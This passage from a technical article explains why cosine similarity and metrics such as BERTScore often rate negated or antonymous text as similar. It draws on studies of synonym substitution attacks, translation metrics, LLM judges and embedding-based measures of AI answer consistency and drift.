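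The samples are too small to rule out these approaches. The first set has only five faithful rewrites, so a different decision on one of them changes balanced accuracy by 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the cross-encoder's 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so its performance could be useful or useless. Frias did not test an encoder retrained on negations, such as HedgeMPNet. Frias suggests either using a judge that reads both texts, but only for kinds of edit it has been shown to catch, or using the cosine check only to detect changes in wording.

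### Filters on word substitutions

Researchers use similar cut-offs when they test whether small changes can fool a text classifier. In a synonym substitution attack, software replaces words until the classifier changes its answer. This is evidence of a weakness only if the text keeps its meaning, so many attacks reject changes that lower the sentence's cosine similarity to the original too much. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tests whether this filter works.

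One study took news texts that an attack had already altered and replaced between one and ten of the altered words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. It compared the passage around each change with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice for similarity filters. Antonyms lowered the average cosine similarity by about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the average above roughly 0.80, while typical cut-offs are around 0.85 or lower. The scores for valid and invalid replacements overlapped so much that no single cut-off could separate them. Other encoders gave similar results.

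The filter matters because attacks generate many bad replacements. Of the 30 words BERT generated for a gap, an average of 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 were antonyms. One attack that takes its replacements from WordNet fooled a classifier on 57% of news texts, but only 20% of the words it swapped in were synonyms in the right sense. Real synonyms alone would therefore probably fool the classifier less often.

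Comparing individual words worked better for antonyms. With counter-fitted vectors, which push antonyms apart, cosine separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.98 (guessing would score 0.5). For wrong-sense synonyms, the area was only 0.63. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "urge" is a wrong-sense synonym for "recommend" because the two words are synonyms only in other sentences.

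### Metrics for generated text

Developers often score machine-written text by comparing it with a reference text. BERTScore, a widely used metric, compares token vectors instead of pooled sentence embeddings. It matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, averages the cosines of these matches in each direction, and combines the two averages into one score. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI agents, uses BERTScore to compare a language model judge's output with and without retrieved documents, and describes the metric as sensitive to meaning.

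This design can still give a negation a high score. Suppose the generated text repeats a ten-word reference and adds only "not". If the ten shared words match with cosines of 0.98 and the best match for "not" has a cosine of 0.50, the average is 0.98 over the reference's words and 0.94 over the generated text's words, which gives a combined score of 0.96.

BERTScore also has a high baseline. Leung, Wein and Schneider (2022), in *Semantic Similarity as a Window into Vector- and Graph-Based Metrics*, compared it with human ratings of 1,138 sentence pairs. BERTScore averaged 0.89 on the 198 pairs that people had rated completely dissimilar, while Sentence-BERT averaged 0.28. In one of these pairs, the first question asks about the difference between "a stock and a bond" and the second about the difference between "a mode and a scale". BERTScore gave the pair 0.94, while Sentence-BERT gave it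 only 0.10 even though the questions share most of their words. Anschütz and colleagues summarise a separate test on 20 sentence pairs, in which both metrics gave negated sentences high scores.

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 translation metrics on 35 kinds of deliberate error, mostly with 1,000 examples of each. Most of the metrics compared the altered and unaltered translations with a human reference translation. BERTScore scored the altered translation below the unaltered one for 98% of critical errors, a group that includes negations and antonyms. BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences, did so for 80%.

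But BERTScore often fell only slightly. The table shows how much several errors lowered three metrics, as a share of the drop caused by replacing the whole translation with a full stop. BLEURT-20 is a neural metric trained on human quality ratings, and NegBLEURT is a version of BLEURT that Anschütz and colleagues retrained on negated sentences.

| Change to the translation | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
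|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Antonym | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wrong gender of pronoun | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| All letters in lower case | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

BERTScore fell more when the translation lost its capital letters than when it reversed the original's meaning. If developers compare systems by average score, a system that sometimes reverses the meaning but stays close to the reference's wording could score higher than one that translates correctly in different words. In one example, BLEURT-20 gave 0.67 to a sentence that both reworded and negated the reference.

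Retraining made NegBLEURT much more sensitive to negation, as it did NegMPNet, the sentence encoder the team trained on the same data. NegBLEURT is much less sensitive than BLEURT-20 to shuffled words (0.05 compared with 0.46). The retraining may not be the cause, because NegBLEURT started from a much smaller version of BLEURT that was already insensitive to swapped words.

The same problem affects systems that grade answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5 to compare a reference answer with its negation and with a language model's answer. The negation was nearly as close to the reference as the model's answer was. In this single example, the encoder still ranked the model's answer first, but a fixed similarity cut-off could easily have accepted both.

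Jiang and colleagues also ran a medical NLI test on pairs of answers and references. GTE got 23.4% right, GPT-4o 59.9%, and BioFinder, a language model they trained for the task, 89.8%. Cosine similarity is a poor basis for NLI labels because a contradiction can score higher than an unrelated statement. An NLI classifier that read both texts together still got only 27.0%, partly because the team had to split long answers for it. Comparing separate embeddings therefore does not explain all the low scores.

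Some evaluations now add a language model as a judge because embedding metrics can miss negation. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of the Czech sentence "Jan chodí do práce" ("Jan goes to work"). Adding the prefix "ne-" to the verb reverses the meaning, but embedding metrics are likely to give the two sentences a high similarity. Judges need testing too. In Bian and colleagues' search test, Qwen3-14B often gave the same grade to two passages with opposite answers.

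### Comparing the answers of AI models

Researchers can also use embeddings to study, with little effort, how AI models behave. To measure consistency, a researcher can ask a model the same question several times and average the cosines between its answers. To measure drift, the researcher can compare answers from different dates or versions. Both methods assume that a high cosine means the answers agree, but "I would report it" and "I would not report it" may also have a high cosine.

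Suppose a model answers a question ten times in similar wording, saying "I would" five times and "I would not" five times. Of the 45 possible pairs of answers, 20 agree and 25 disagree. If agreeing pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.97 and disagreeing pairs 0.94, the average is 0.95. A second model says "I would" every time but explains itself differently, and its answers have an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The first model looks more consistent by this measure, even though an even split produces the most disagreeing pairs possible among ten yes-or-no answers.

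A drift score can fail in the same way. If an update turns a refusal into agreement by removing "not", the score may barely change, but it may change a lot if an update only makes the answers friendlier. Frias reports that one vendor treats a cosine below 0.85 as meaningful drift. At that cut-off, the change from "withhold" to "administer" would not count as drift. Frias also cites a 2026 paper by Rath that suggests embedding measures of AI agents' behaviour are less sensitive than human judgment to changes in meaning.

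The risk that opposite answers will score as similar depends on the question and the encoder. Long answers on opposite sides usually contain different reasons, which may lower their cosine, and encoders trained on NLI data separate short contradictions better. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can avoid much of the problem if people or a tested classifier label each answer's position and the researchers then count how often the labels match. Cosine can still measure how much the wording varies.

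*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) describes a more general form of this mistake, in which researchers treat a geometric property of embeddings as a measure of something like novelty or bias without enough validation. It explains the mistake by splitting an embedding into c, which reflects what the researcher wants to measure, and z, which reflects everything else, such as topic and style. The dot product of two embeddings is then c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂, and the cosine mostly reflects z if z is much longer than c.

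Li, Yu and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social concepts. Eleven gave good evidence that their results were stable, but only one showed convincingly that its measure agreed with an independent measure of the same concept. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from influences such as topic and style, although 11 gave partial evidence. The papers were not about the consistency of AI models, and the review did not check whether independent raters agreed on the coding. But the results show why stability is not enough, since a measure can consistently measure the wrong thing.

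The team demonstrated part of its proposed validation procedure on a measure of gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the measure, with different encoders, pooling methods and text formatting, agreed well with each other. However, features meant to represent topic explained 78% of the variation in the score. Those features came from word counts, so they probably included words such as "thanks", which express gratitude. The result therefore shows how hard it can be to separate a concept from the words that express it, but not that the measure was mostly wrong.

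The same tests could apply to a consistency score for AI models. A researcher would first check how well word overlap and answer length predict the score. People would then judge whether pairs of answers agree, and the researcher would test whether the cosine predicts their judgments better than overlap and length alone. Shared wording could produce a high correlation with human judgment if few pairs disagreed in similar words, so the sample would need to include such pairs, along with pairs that agree in different words.
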